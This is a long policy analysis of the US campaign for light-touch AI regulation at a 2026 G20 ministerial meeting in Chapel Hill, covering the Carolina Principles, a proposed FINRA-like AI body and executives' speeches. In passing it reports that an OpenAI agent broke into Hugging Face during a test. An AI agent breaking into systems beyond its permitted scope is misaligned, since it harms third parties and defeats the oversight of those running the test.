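American officials were also discussing whether to set up a new organisation for AI, something they would ask other governments not to do. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises the US brokerage firms that fund it. Its authority comes from a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA can investigate firms, fine them and exclude them from the market.

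Thomas writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that he proposed a FINRA-style body for AI in April and that Google adopted the structure in June. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan for independent experts, funded by the industry, to examine frontier models. The experts would work with government laboratories to develop tests for cyber and biological threats (Claims Journal, 2026). Bloomberg then reported that the administration was considering a similar body. According to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, under which the new body would report to the SEC, but Trump had not yet reviewed it.

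David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said in July that the idea of a FINRA for AI had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). On 1 September he told the G20 ministers that he opposed a new regulatory body because a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI. The two statements are compatible if Sacks does not regard an industry body as a regulator, but FINRA's history makes that distinction hard to maintain. As the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, pointed out, the SEC has gradually taken more control over such bodies' decisions, and most brokers have no practical way to do business outside FINRA. A FINRA for AI might eventually become part of a government regulator, even if it were set up as an alternative to one.

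The administration had not decided whether to create the body when the ministers met. Officials had drafted an executive order to create it, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled. On 3 September the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described the proposal as under consideration and defended it by arguing that frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking.

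### Rivalry in Washington and laws in the states

Divisions within the government could explain part of the apparent inconsistency. OSTP promoted the Carolina Principles, while Commerce runs both the bureau that enforces export controls and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. One source described OSTP to Axios as a shop of "thinkers". The two offices reportedly disagreed even over whether to mention data centres at the Chapel Hill meeting. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news".

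Rivalry does not explain much, though. Lutnick signed the June order to Anthropic and co-hosted the ministers who adopted the principles. The executive order on pre-release review lists the commerce secretary and the president's science adviser, Kratsios, among the officials to consult. Both hosts therefore knew what the US government was doing about frontier models when they asked other governments for restraint.

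The administration also pushed for lighter AI regulation at home by opposing state laws. Congress has passed no general AI law, but some states have passed their own. California and New York have laws on the developers of frontier models, and Colorado has one on algorithmic discrimination. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and the Justice Department set up a task force to do so. The department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

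An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration also needed Congress. In March 2026, the administration proposed a single national standard that would override many state rules. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Advisers Urge Congress to Pass National Set of Rules* (2026) quoted Kratsios, who argued for the standard because innovators needed certainty, "something that only Congress can provide". A bipartisan draft in June would have temporarily suspended certain state laws, but Congress had passed no such law by September.

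The state laws make it less accurate to describe the US as a country without AI regulation. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission made this point in Axios' *EU tech chief*, saying that Americans often arrive at "very similar things" through state law and the courts, and that the contrast with the EU was not "so like black and white". She added that the EU was preparing its own arrangements for testing models before release and giving trusted partners early access.

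### The charge of inconsistency

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that the government now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may use them. It says the review is voluntary "in name only", because the treatment of Anthropic showed other developers what could happen to a company that displeased the government. If this is right, the US was asking the G20 to rely on existing law and voluntary measures while running an unpublished licensing system at home.

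Voluntary review and export controls are consistent with the White House official's literal request, which was that governments not create new organisations for AI. The US had created no such organisation by 2 September. The review uses officials who already had other duties, and the June letter cited a 2018 export law and a bureau that already enforced it. A FINRA-like body had been discussed but not set up. The Carolina Principles also leave room for some new rules. Rozen reported that, in Kratsios's prepared remarks to the ministers, the idea was to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", and a model that can break into well-defended networks is arguably such a consideration.

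The reply is much weaker about what the controls do. A company that must wait for official approval before a launch is in much the same position whether the approval comes from a new agency or several old ones. The evidence that companies do have to wait is suggestive but thin. It consists mainly of one compulsory order, withdrawn after 18 days, and one launch that OpenAI delayed on request. When Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed OpenAI's later model Astra, he said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, said that voluntary arrangements with broad participation tend to become expectations, which is a more cautious claim than the Center for American Progress made. It seems about right for the summer of 2026, when "de facto licensing" described where the policy was heading better than it described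 a settled system.

Relying on existing law did not give companies the certainty that Kratsios himself has argued for. Light-touch regulation is attractive to them largely because they already know the old rules, but in June the Commerce Department interpreted an old law in a way that contradicted its own published advice, and from August developers faced classified tests and an unpublished framework. A new statute with public criteria might well have been less burdensome.

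Most G20 members could not have copied the American approach either. The US government can influence a model's release informally because the leading developers are American companies, and it can restrict foreign access because it controls their exports. Indonesia and Brazil have no such power over OpenAI. To influence how a frontier model is offered to their citizens, they have to rely mostly on domestic law and an office that can apply it. A foreign developer could submit a model to the American review, but Ropes & Gray warned that giving it to an American intelligence agency might raise security concerns in the developer's own country. It was also unclear in August whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment on the framework, and Britain did not respond.

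## What the US asked for in August 2026 and why

The US request became public on 27 August 2026, five days before the Innovation Ministerial, in a Reuters story mostly about the guest list. *OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs to speak at tech-focused G20 meeting* (Singh and Rozen, 2026) cited an unnamed White House official, who said the US would try to persuade G20 members to sign a non-binding agreement to regulate AI with a light touch. Under it, members would be asked to avoid creating new regulatory bodies and to work with private companies on testing emerging technologies. A shorter version from the same day (Rozen and Singh, 2026) has the guest list but not the official's remarks, so Reuters probably added them in an update.

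On 1 September, Rozen reported further requests in a speech that Michael Kratsios had prepared for the ministers. Governments that adopted the Carolina Principles would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", invest in basic research and strengthen commercial opportunities for new technology.

### What the requests would mean in practice

The request for no new regulators would have mattered most, but it has the least evidence behind it. It is part of the agreement in the August story, while in the September story it is something the US will press for. It is missing from both the commitments that Rozen took from Kratsios's speech and Gökkoyun's account of the speech. However, according to Hürriyet Daily News, Kratsios had re-posted a Bloomberg report that described the principles as a commitment to avoid new AI regulators, so he seems not to have minded the description. The ministers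 adopted no such clause. Negotiators could have removed it in the last few days, but they had apparently done most of the bargaining by then, so the official was more likely describing what the US wanted than what the draft contained.

Testing technologies with private companies can mean two things. Government scientists might examine a model for dangerous abilities with the developer's help, as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does. Or a government might let a company try a product in real conditions, such as driverless buses on one route, to see whether it works. The official did not say which meaning was intended, but the adopted text is closer to the second. The difference matters for a country like Indonesia, which can offer a bus route but cannot examine an unreleased OpenAI model unless OpenAI agrees.

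The request about novel considerations puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule. If criminals use AI to imitate a woman's voice and persuade her father to send them money, fraud law already covers this, and a special law on AI voices might add little. A legislature has a better reason to act if an AI agent buys goods that its owner never wanted, because a court may not know whether the owner has to pay. Reuters summarised the American position as avoiding new rules for AI, but Kratsios's wording is milder. It allows new rules wherever a government finds something novel, and he did not propose that anyone else check the finding.

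The request to fund basic research was the least contentious. It had little to do with light-touch regulation, but every government could support it, including those that did not want to loosen their rules.

### The argument from the life cycle of technologies

In arguing for the principles, Kratsios told the ministers that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy ...", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). In his account, new technologies differ but pass through similar stages, from research through testing and first sales to wide use. At each stage governments face familiar decisions, such as how to attract investment or win public trust, so they can agree on principles for each stage and apply them to whatever technology comes next.

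With a delivery drone, for example, the government's main decision during the design stage is whether to fund the work. Once there is a prototype, the aviation authority might let the company fly it over a few farms under supervision. When the company wants to deliver parcels in a city, the authority applies its airspace and safety rules, changing those that assume a pilot on board. A health ministry could follow much the same sequence for an AI program that reads X-rays, using its own experts and rules. The three parts of the Carolina Principles roughly match these stages.

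This is a sensible way to avoid writing a new law for each invention, and it explains why the text covers emerging technologies and not just AI. But it does not support the request about regulators very well. Governments have often created specialised agencies for important technologies, such as the American aviation and medicines regulators, so following history might mean creating another. A supporter of the US position could fairly reply that such agencies usually came later, once people knew the dangers. The US government began licensing pilots and aircraft in 1927, more than twenty years after the first powered flight. However, AI products have reached hundreds of millions of people much faster than aircraft did.

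The stages also fit frontier models less well than drones. Frontier models can cause harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. Yet the argument treats supervised testing as the safer stage, and the adopted text gives this as a reason to consider faster approval for pilot projects. The stages can also come out of order, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model after its release and give it abilities that its developer never tested.

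According to Gökkoyun, Kratsios said that countries adopting the principles would be accepting common goals, not taking a step towards harmonising their legal systems. He had told Fox News in December 2025 that rules should be "tailored to each nation's priorities". These assurances are hard to reconcile with the official's request. A government might decide that its priorities require an AI agency, and if regulation is a matter for each country, it is unclear why Washington should object.

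Kratsios also made a more practical argument, that the American approach had worked. He credited US progress in AI to "flexible policy frameworks" that encourage private investment and give companies regulatory clarity, Axios reported. Flexible policy may well have helped, but the US also has unusually deep capital markets, leading universities and most of the companies that design advanced AI chips, which another country would not get by copying the policy alone.

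### Stated and attributed motives

The administration's stated motive in Chapel Hill was general prosperity. "We want more growth and innovation around the world," Kratsios said at the closing news conference, according to The Star. Before the meeting, he had talked about lowering barriers to AI adoption and training workers.

The administration had stated a more self-interested motive elsewhere. Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, told Asian and Pacific governments that the US wanted to remain the leader in AI and "to be the global partner of choice". In a 2025 order on AI exports, President Trump directed diplomats to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulatory environments for American AI, according to Benzinga's *US to Tell G20* (2026). Lighter regulation abroad was therefore part of US export policy a year before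 the G20 request. No official seems to have said that the Carolina Principles serve that policy, but it is a fairly safe inference.

Competition with China is partly a stated motive and partly an attributed one. The administration defends its hands-off approach to AI regulation at home as necessary to beat China, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Tells G20 Governments to Back Off From Regulating AI*. This cannot be the whole reason for taking the approach to the G20, because China is a member. If light rules speed up a country's AI industry, persuading China to adopt them would speed up China's industry too.

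Vivek Chilukuri, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offered a better explanation. Chinese open-weight models are becoming more capable and more widely used, even by American companies. He told Reuters that this had made the administration more anxious to ensure that "the rest of the world stays within the American tech ecosystem". On this view, the US mainly cares about the rules in third countries. If Brazil required an agency to approve each new model, for example, OpenAI would have to wait before selling there. Brazilian programmers could still download a Chinese open-weight model, because its developer would not need an office or a contract in Brazil. Strict rules could therefore hold back American companies more than their Chinese competitors.

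Chilukuri's explanation is an outside observer's interpretation of the government's behaviour, and it has some limits. A regulator could also discourage banks and ministries from using Chinese models, for instance by requiring security checks that those models might fail, which would help American companies. Howard Lutnick did not sound anxious, at least in public. In Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026), he described the relationship between American and Chinese models as "teacher-student" and was confident that the US would stay ahead.

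China was also offering other governments an alternative. In July, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, Benzinga reported. Benzinga called it a new AI regulator, which seems exaggerated because it is a forum for governments to discuss AI governance rather than an agency with power over companies. But it gives those three G20 members somewhere else to work on AI rules.

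The US goals also largely match the thinking of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of them American, according to the Reuters report in Insurance Journal. These companies want less regulation or a part in writing it, because government requirements could delay new models or force changes to them. The version of the report in GDN, a Bahraini newspaper, named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that would benefit. Gizmodo cites critics who claim that the policy enriches AI companies while treating the harm to everyone else as collateral damage.

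The companies probably benefit, but that does not prove that the administration acted for their sake. A government that sincerely believed in light regulation would have made the same request. The companies also wanted different things. Anthropic had asked in June for a law on unsafe releases, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an independent body to test frontier models. The Next Web argued that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than countries with none. This would be true whatever American officials privately thought, and it gives other governments a reason to judge the request by their own circumstances.

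### Whether AI needs its own regulator

David Sacks made the most detailed public case against a new regulator when he spoke to the ministers by video. He had no government post by then, but his position matched the official's. According to IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026), he thought the worst option would be an "FDA for AI", an agency that approves models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. He argued that approving a medicine or an aircraft can take years, while AI companies release new models every two months, so models would get stuck in a queue. He also doubted that the young founders of Google and Meta could have got their products through such a process. He preferred to regulate products after they had succeeded and people understood their effects better.

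Sacks argued against a system of approvals, which is a narrower objection than the White House official's request. An agency could investigate accidents, inspect companies' records or order them to fix a dangerous model without making them wait for approval. Sacks was open to audits and new transparency requirements. Someone has to check an audit, so the remaining question is whether an existing office or a new one should do it.

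His point about young founders is also weaker for frontier models than for AI products in general. Sacks estimated that about $800 billion was going into AI infrastructure in 2026, and few young founders can afford to train a leading model. A regulator could leave small companies alone by examining only the most capable models. But in a few years, small companies may be able to build models with abilities that only the largest companies can produce today. The regulator would then end up supervising them too, unless it kept raising its threshold.

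A better argument against a new agency is that it would either duplicate the work of existing regulators or lack their expertise. Sacks pointed out that existing laws cover fraud, discrimination, privacy, defective products and copyright. Suppose a company wants to sell a program that detects tumours. The medicines authority will ask how many tumours the program misses and whether doctors are likely to trust it too much. If there is also an AI agency, the company will have to submit a second set of documents, and the two offices may disagree. The AI agency would need to hire doctors to judge the program properly, then pilots and bankers to judge other products, until it had duplicated much of the existing government. If it didn't hire these experts, it would lack the knowledge to make such decisions.

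The other serious worry is that governments would lock in the rules too early. An agency founded in 2023 might have organised its work around chatbots, and then had to deal with AI agents that act for hours without supervision. The Next Web noted that governments would also be appointing staff for circumstances that will have changed. Agencies can adapt, but their legal powers often depend on definitions that only a legislature can amend, and they rarely recommend their own abolition. A temporary agency, or one whose powers lapse unless the legislature renews them, would reduce but not eliminate this problem.

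The case for a dedicated regulator is strongest where a model belongs to no sector. If a general-purpose model tends to invent facts, the medicines authority may notice it in a medical product, the financial regulator in an investment product and the education ministry in a tutoring program, but none may have the power to make the developer correct the underlying model. Some uses fall outside every sector regulator's remit. A chatbot that people treat as a friend is not a medical device, even if lonely teenagers rely on it as they might on a therapist. Consumer law may apply once someone has been harmed, but no office is responsible for looking for the problem beforehand.

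Duplication can also be an argument for a new agency. If ten regulators each test the same model for their own field, each needs access to it, computers to run the tests and engineers who know what to look for. One specialised office could do the common technical work once and share the results. This matters more because few people can do the work, and AI companies can pay them far more than governments do. A country that hires thirty of them will probably learn more by putting them in one office than by sending three to each of ten regulators.

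Such an office could be limited to testing models and advising the medicines authority, which would still decide whether a hospital may use the program. That would keep most of the advantages of sector-specific regulation and fill its main technical gap. But an office that can only advise could not compel a developer to grant access or act on a dangerous result. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) raised a similar objection when AI executives offered the G7 governments a common framework for setting standards. It recommended accepting the offer only if governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. An existing authority could still handle enforcement if its powers covered the model itself and not just one of its uses.

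The American position is convincing for most AI products, because the hard questions are about medicine, credit or aviation, and regulators already employ people who understand those fields. It is much less convincing for general-purpose frontier models. The best arrangement also depends on which institutions a country already has. A government with no centre for testing models might reasonably want a new office just to find out what its hospitals and banks are buying.

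## The ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, 1–2 September 2026

Michael Kratsios and Howard Lutnick, whose offices were competing for influence over AI policy, split the Innovation Ministerial. Kratsios ran the first day, when technology executives addressed the ministers by video. Lutnick ran the second day and interviewed four executives on stage. Axios reported that he had wanted only guests who would travel to Chapel Hill.

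The audience was mainly ministers for commerce, science and technology. It included the ministers from China and Japan, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission, and Chris McDonald, Britain's minister for science, innovation and investment. Lutnick met Turkish officials on the Tuesday, according to Axios, so Türkiye was almost certainly represented too. Most of the bargaining was apparently over, so the executives could do little to change the Carolina Principles, but they might still influence how ministers applied them at home.

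### Tuesday's speakers

Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, was the first guest. Kratsios asked him what foreign governments should and should not do, and Musk answered that new things "must be default legal as opposed to default illegal", Axios reported. He meant that a company should be free to sell a new product without permission unless a law forbids it. He accused the European Union of doing the opposite. Most countries do both, depending on the product, requiring approval for a new vaccine, for example, but not for a new video game. His complaint about the EU is exaggerated for AI, because most AI systems need no approval under the EU AI Act.

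Musk also worried about electricity. He expected a serious shortage as early as 2027 and urged leaders outside China to develop new energy sources for data centres. ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial talks spotlight AI, data centers* (2026) reports that he expected AI to add 20 to 30 per cent to the world economy, worth $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year, which he called a rough estimate.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the ministers not to restrict open-weight models. Insurance Journal pointed out that Meta has recently tried to become a leader in such models. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep theirs closed, so a restriction would hurt Meta more than them. There is also a good public-interest argument for open weights. A hospital in Brazil could run such a model on its own computers, keep patient records on site, and continue using the model if Washington cut off foreign users, as it did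 with Anthropic's models in June.

Zuckerberg also complained that Meta could not find enough carpenters and electricians to build its data centres. Like the shortage of power, this is a real obstacle for AI companies, but lighter AI regulation would do little to remove it.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the governments to set up safety tests for AI systems. 정 (2026) reported in *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야* that Hassabis expected AI to cut drug development from years to weeks and thought human-level AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. His request for tests is consistent with these views, since anyone who expects a change that large has reason to expect some large accidents.

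David Sacks, who argued against a new AI regulator, also defended data centres. He told the ministers that data centres could lower electricity prices if AI companies built their own power plants, but could raise them if the companies competed with residents for existing power. Kratsios made a similar argument to reporters and called data centres "a community decision".

### Wednesday's speakers

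Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, opened the second day. He compared AI to water, roads and electricity, and told the ministers that every country needed to build the infrastructure for it. Nvidia makes the chips used in most AI data centres, so a government that took his advice would probably become a customer. He also dismissed the fear that AI would eliminate all jobs as "nonsense", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Nvidia Boss Presses G20 Ministers to Build AI Infrastructure* (2026). He argued that AI automates tasks but leaves the purpose of a job intact. A radiologist, for example, would still be responsible for the diagnosis after a program had read the scans. However, his argument does not rule out the hospital needing fewer radiologists.

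One widely repeated figure from Huang's talk is probably wrong. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms* reported that Nvidia would invest nearly $1 trillion in American infrastructure in 2026. ABC11's *Policymakers, tech leaders discuss AI growth, workforce needs at G20 event* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that "we" would invest it. He most likely meant the whole industry, since Sacks put total AI infrastructure spending that year at about $800 billion.

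Huang advised governments to regulate actual harm and leave "theoretical and hypothetical harm" alone. He thought companies should take responsibility themselves for developing AI safely. He also wanted looser rules for building data centres, according to Yildirim (2026), in *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders to Hop on Trump’s*.

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke next and described building data centres as a bigger industrial effort than the nineteenth-century railways. He praised a post in which President Trump had defended data centres, and pointed out that Anthropic and the other major AI companies had signed the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which they bring their own power supply. *Lutnick* (ABC11 and Curi, 2026) does not quote him mentioning safety or the law on unsafe releases that Anthropic had asked for in June.

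The company's recent history may explain this. Brown had helped repair Anthropic's relations with the White House after the June export controls, partly through several conversations with Lutnick. The day before the interview, Lutnick said the administration now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Anthropic still wanted regulation, but a stage shared with Lutnick was a bad place to ask for it.

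Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke at lunchtime. He told the ministers that they could regulate AI in many ways but that using it was "non-negotiable". He repeatedly compared it to electricity, which people also use for things he dislikes. He said OpenAI wanted to constrain its models enough to prevent catastrophes and otherwise respect each country's sovereignty. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks* quoted him as saying that "worry is warranted", because worry is how people anticipate problems. In *OpenAI執行長阿特曼，出席G20創新部長會議*, 陳 (2026) reported his warning that cyber and biological risks could hold back AI if nobody dealt with them in time.

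Altman was blunter in an interview at the meeting, telling Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Axios also reported that he thought working closely with government safety institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved. He had a new model to promote, and warnings about its power also help to advertise it, but they went against his hosts' aim of getting governments to worry less.

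Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, was Lutnick's last guest. His message was as positive as Huang's, according to *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Outside the hotel, people protested against data centres and the pollution they cause. AFP counted between 100 and 200 protesters on Wednesday, while Quiroz-Gutierrez reported hundreds. In an Economist/YouGov poll published that week, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area.

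### Where the companies disagreed

Every speaker wanted faster adoption of AI, but they disagreed about risk and about what a government should do before a model goes wrong. The Star reported that Musk, Huang and Altman all supported faster adoption and a hands-off approach to regulation, which is accurate about adoption but leaves out the disagreement.

The biggest disagreement was between Hassabis, who wanted governments to set up tests, and Huang, who wanted companies to look after safety themselves. Zuckerberg's request could also conflict with Hassabis's. If a test found that a new closed model could break into bank networks, its developer could release it with extra safeguards. Users can remove those safeguards from an open-weight model, so the only effective response may be not to publish it. A government that acts on the test results could therefore accept Zuckerberg's advice for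 most open-weight models, but it could not promise never to restrict one.

Altman and Huang also differed on infrastructure. Huang told every country to build it, whereas Altman said that some could rent computing power abroad. Renting is cheaper for a smaller economy, but it leaves the country dependent on whoever owns the machines.

These positions mostly match what each company sells. Google and OpenAI can also afford safety tests more easily than a small competitor can. But an argument can serve a company's interests and still be right, so ministers had to judge each request on its merits. The Carolina Principles do not include Musk's default, promise to leave open-weight models alone, or ask governments to wait for actual harm.

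### Actual and hypothetical harm

Huang's advice is sensible for many AI products. For example, if a shop's chatbot promises refunds that the shop then refuses to pay, customers complain, a court or consumer office makes the shop pay, and other shops check their chatbots. The harm is small and can be repaired with money. The government can also learn from the complaints whether it needs a new rule and what the rule should cover. A rule written beforehand would impose costs on every shop, including those whose chatbots work properly.

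Waiting to regulate is much harder to defend when nobody can undo the harm. If a developer published an open-weight model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, a law passed after an outbreak could restrict later models but could not recall the copies already released.

Waiting also works badly for rare disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI-assisted attack on banks that would cost $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion a year. A rule that halved the risk would save an average of $2.5 billion a year, so it would be worth having even if it cost $1 billion. Yet there is a 90 per cent chance that ten years would pass without an attack, so a government that waited for actual harm would probably believe throughout the decade that it had been right to wait.

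The same calculation can support Huang. If the true chance is 0.01 per cent a year, the rule saves only $25 million and still costs $1 billion. Ten years without the harm would hardly help a government decide between the two estimates, because both make that outcome likely. Hypothetical harm is hard to regulate because the decision depends on the size of the danger, and for a new technology the estimates may be little better than guesses.

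Rules based on guesses can also miss the real danger. A rule about releasing models to the public, for instance, would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test. Precautions can themselves do damage, as when safeguards hampered Hugging Face's investigation. Companies that have paid to comply with a mistaken rule may defend it because it keeps out competitors.

But Huang's two categories leave out the evidence that regulators use most. An aviation authority that finds a crack in a wing grounds the aircraft, even though nobody has been hurt. The crack is neither harm nor speculation. Similarly, if safety testers find that a model can break into well-defended networks, a government knows something definite about the model before there is a victim. Hassabis's proposal therefore helps with the problem of guesswork, but only partly, because testers find only the dangers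 they look for, and a test can itself go wrong, as OpenAI's did.

Kratsios did not adopt Huang's standard of waiting for damage either. At the closing news conference, IANS reported, he gave drone deliveries as an example of a technology that needed new regulation, because existing aviation rules were not designed for them on a large scale. He did not require that a drone injure someone first. By that reasoning, a government could write a rule for AI agents as soon as it saw that existing law did not cover them.

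Huang's other claim, that safety is the companies' job, is partly true, because developers know their models best and an accident can ruin their reputation. However, a developer would suffer only a small part of the harm if its model helped attackers shut down a banking system, and it loses customers if it spends months on tests while a competitor releases a similar model. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) therefore wants to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

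For frontier models, the best course is probably to require information first. Governments can require companies to run safety tests and report incidents promptly without predicting exactly what will go wrong, and can save detailed prohibitions for dangers found this way. These requirements may turn out to have been unnecessary, but they burden companies far less than a general system of approvals would, and they give governments a chance to act before the harm is irreversible.

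### What other governments said

Virkkunen was in the audience when the executives criticized EU regulation. In reply, she agreed that the EU should simplify its rules and make life "easier, simpler, faster" for businesses, Axios reported. But on the Monday before the meeting, the EU had classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings stricter scrutiny under its Digital Services Act.

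She also raised that summer's attacks by AI models and told Bloomberg that governments should prepare for such risks together. The EU was already discussing tests of AI models before their release with its partners in the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies. Her request would meet even Huang's test, because the break-in at Hugging Face was an actual harm.

McDonald, the British minister, said that governments had to pursue growth from AI while protecting public trust. He called this being pragmatic, not "an evangelist for the technology". Jiji Press reported that Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, promised to work towards the "social implementation" of AI, a phrase Japanese officials use for bringing technology into everyday use. His promise was closer to the American message, but it concerned adoption and left open how Japan would regulate AI.

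China's attendance was surprising. Earlier that week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV had called leading American models "distorted", accused the US of using safety limits to control the technology, and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models, The Star reported. Lutnick nevertheless met Chinese officials and said that they had discussed "how we could work together". However, he saw no reason to ease the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, probably the concession China wanted most.

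### How the ministers reached consensus

Lutnick gave the fullest public account of the negotiation, and it was flattering. He said after the meeting that getting everyone to agree had been "an enormous amount of work". IANS reported him as saying that governments sometimes stay out of a consensus just to make a point, but that this time they kept to the subjects under discussion and did not let politics overwhelm them. It helped that South Africa, the G20 member with which the US had quarrelled most openly, was not there. China also had a reason to avoid a dispute, because President Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump in Washington a few weeks later.

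Virkkunen's account was much shorter but agreed with his on the main point. She told Bloomberg that it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries" on a topic like AI. Neither said which governments had objected or what the US had given up.

The copyright passage in the ministerial statement gives some idea of the bargaining. Lutnick told the ministers that AI companies should be free to train their models on copyrighted works, Yildirim reported. The administration was making a similar argument in an American court, where it supported OpenAI against the New York Times. But in the statement, the ministers mention "prior and express consent" alongside exceptions to copyright, and leave the matter to each member's own legal process. A country that makes AI companies ask authors for permission could sign that as easily as the US could. American negotiators may have asked for more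 and failed, or known from the start that they would not get it.

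## The text of the Carolina Principles and the ministerial statement

The Carolina Principles are four pages long and never mention artificial intelligence. The G20 ministers wrote instead about "emerging technologies", so the text applies to chatbots, delivery drones and quantum computers alike. Three companion documents do mention AI: the ministerial statement; the AI Prosperity Objectives, a list of aims on skills; and the AI Prosperity Compact, a pledge for companies and universities.

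### The preamble and the three parts

The preamble begins with the benefits ministers expect, such as higher productivity and new jobs. To achieve these, they call for "all levels of government" to design policies that intentionally promote innovation. In a federal country this includes the states, so the Trump administration could quote the phrase against California's AI law. Ministers then adopt Kratsios's argument that new technologies pass through similar stages and raise similar questions at each. The rest of the preamble mostly qualifies the principles. Ministers say governments should apply them "in a flexible manner" because members have different legal systems and circumstances, and technologies mature at different speeds.

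The three parts that follow correspond to the stages of a technology's life, and each opens with "We aim to". Part I, on research, has seven aims. Governments aim to fund basic research, partly to attract private investors, and to combine public and private money as a technology moves from idea to product. A battery company, for example, might get a grant for laboratory work, share the cost of a pilot factory with a public fund, and raise venture capital once it has customers. Other aims include simpler grant applications, better research facilities and closer links between laboratories and investors. The most unusual aim is to preserve and share what researchers learned from abandoned projects. This could save others from repeating a failed experiment, though a company may not want competitors to know what it tried.

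Part II covers testing and first sales. Four of its eight aims concern trials and the rules for them, and the other four concern helping inventors find money and customers. A government might pay for results instead of work, for instance by offering a prize for the first battery to pass a specified test. It might also buy a new product for its own use, give guidelines to early adopters, or introduce researchers to companies.

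Part III covers wider adoption. Its first six aims are about regulation, and the last three are about infrastructure, training and voluntary international cooperation.

At most ten of the twenty-four aims concern regulation, so "light-touch" describes less than half of the document. Most of the other aims would have governments do more, by funding research, buying products and training workers. Many of these non-regulatory aims resemble the active industrial policies of governments such as China's and France's.

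### The clauses on regulation

Governments aim to offer regulatory sandboxes and "experimental exemptions from select regulatory provisions" (II.1). Suppose a bank wants an AI program to approve small loans, but the rules require a loan officer to sign each decision. The financial regulator could waive the signature for 500 customers for six months and keep the power to stop the trial. Ministers limited this aim to supervised settings, "where appropriate", with suitable risk management and within existing law. The principles do not give the regulator any new legal power to waive the signature.

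Governments also aim to support real-world testing, where companies can try out voluntary industry standards early (II.3), and to use the results when they write or revise rules (II.4). A sandbox can lead to more regulation as well as less. If the bank's trial showed that the program rejects too many self-employed people, for example, the regulator might add a new requirement. Under the Principles, pilot projects should be candidates for faster approval because "supervised environments carry lower risk" (II.5). That is a reasonable assumption for 500 small loans, but it depends on whether the supervision can contain the harm.

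For products in general use, governments aim to apply existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate" (III.1). They also aim to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and to fill gaps without duplicating existing protections (III.2). "Adequately" is probably the most useful word for a government that wants to regulate, because some existing law applies to almost any harm. If an AI program falsely accuses a teacher of a crime, for example, the teacher can sue for libel, but a legislature could argue that libel law is inadequate because few teachers can afford to sue.

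The ministerial statement summarises the same clause without that word, as covering what existing frameworks "cannot address". Read strictly, this wording leaves much less room for new rules. The principles' fuller wording should count for more because the statement is only a summary, but an opponent of new rules can quote the shorter version.

Ministers also want regulatory clarity (III.3). Where existing rules "do not fit neatly", regulators should have the flexibility to decide how a product can comply. Once they have decided, the arrangement should stay clear, transparent and predictable. Companies would still face uncertainty while regulators were deciding, and this might be most of the time if the technology changes quickly.

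One aim is to promote "performance-based" standards (III.4), which specify a result but not how to achieve it. For example, a rule might require a delivery robot to stop at least a metre from any pedestrian, without specifying which sensors it uses. This lets engineers find cheaper or better methods. Such a standard only works if someone can measure the result, which is harder when the requirement is that a chatbot should not manipulate people.

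Governments also aim to update old rules when evidence shows that they no longer suit the technology (III.5). This applies equally to rules that have become too strict and rules that have become too weak, although supporters of lighter regulation may read it as a promise to loosen rules. A rule that lets banks identify customers by voice over the phone, for example, needs tightening if thieves can now copy those voices with AI.

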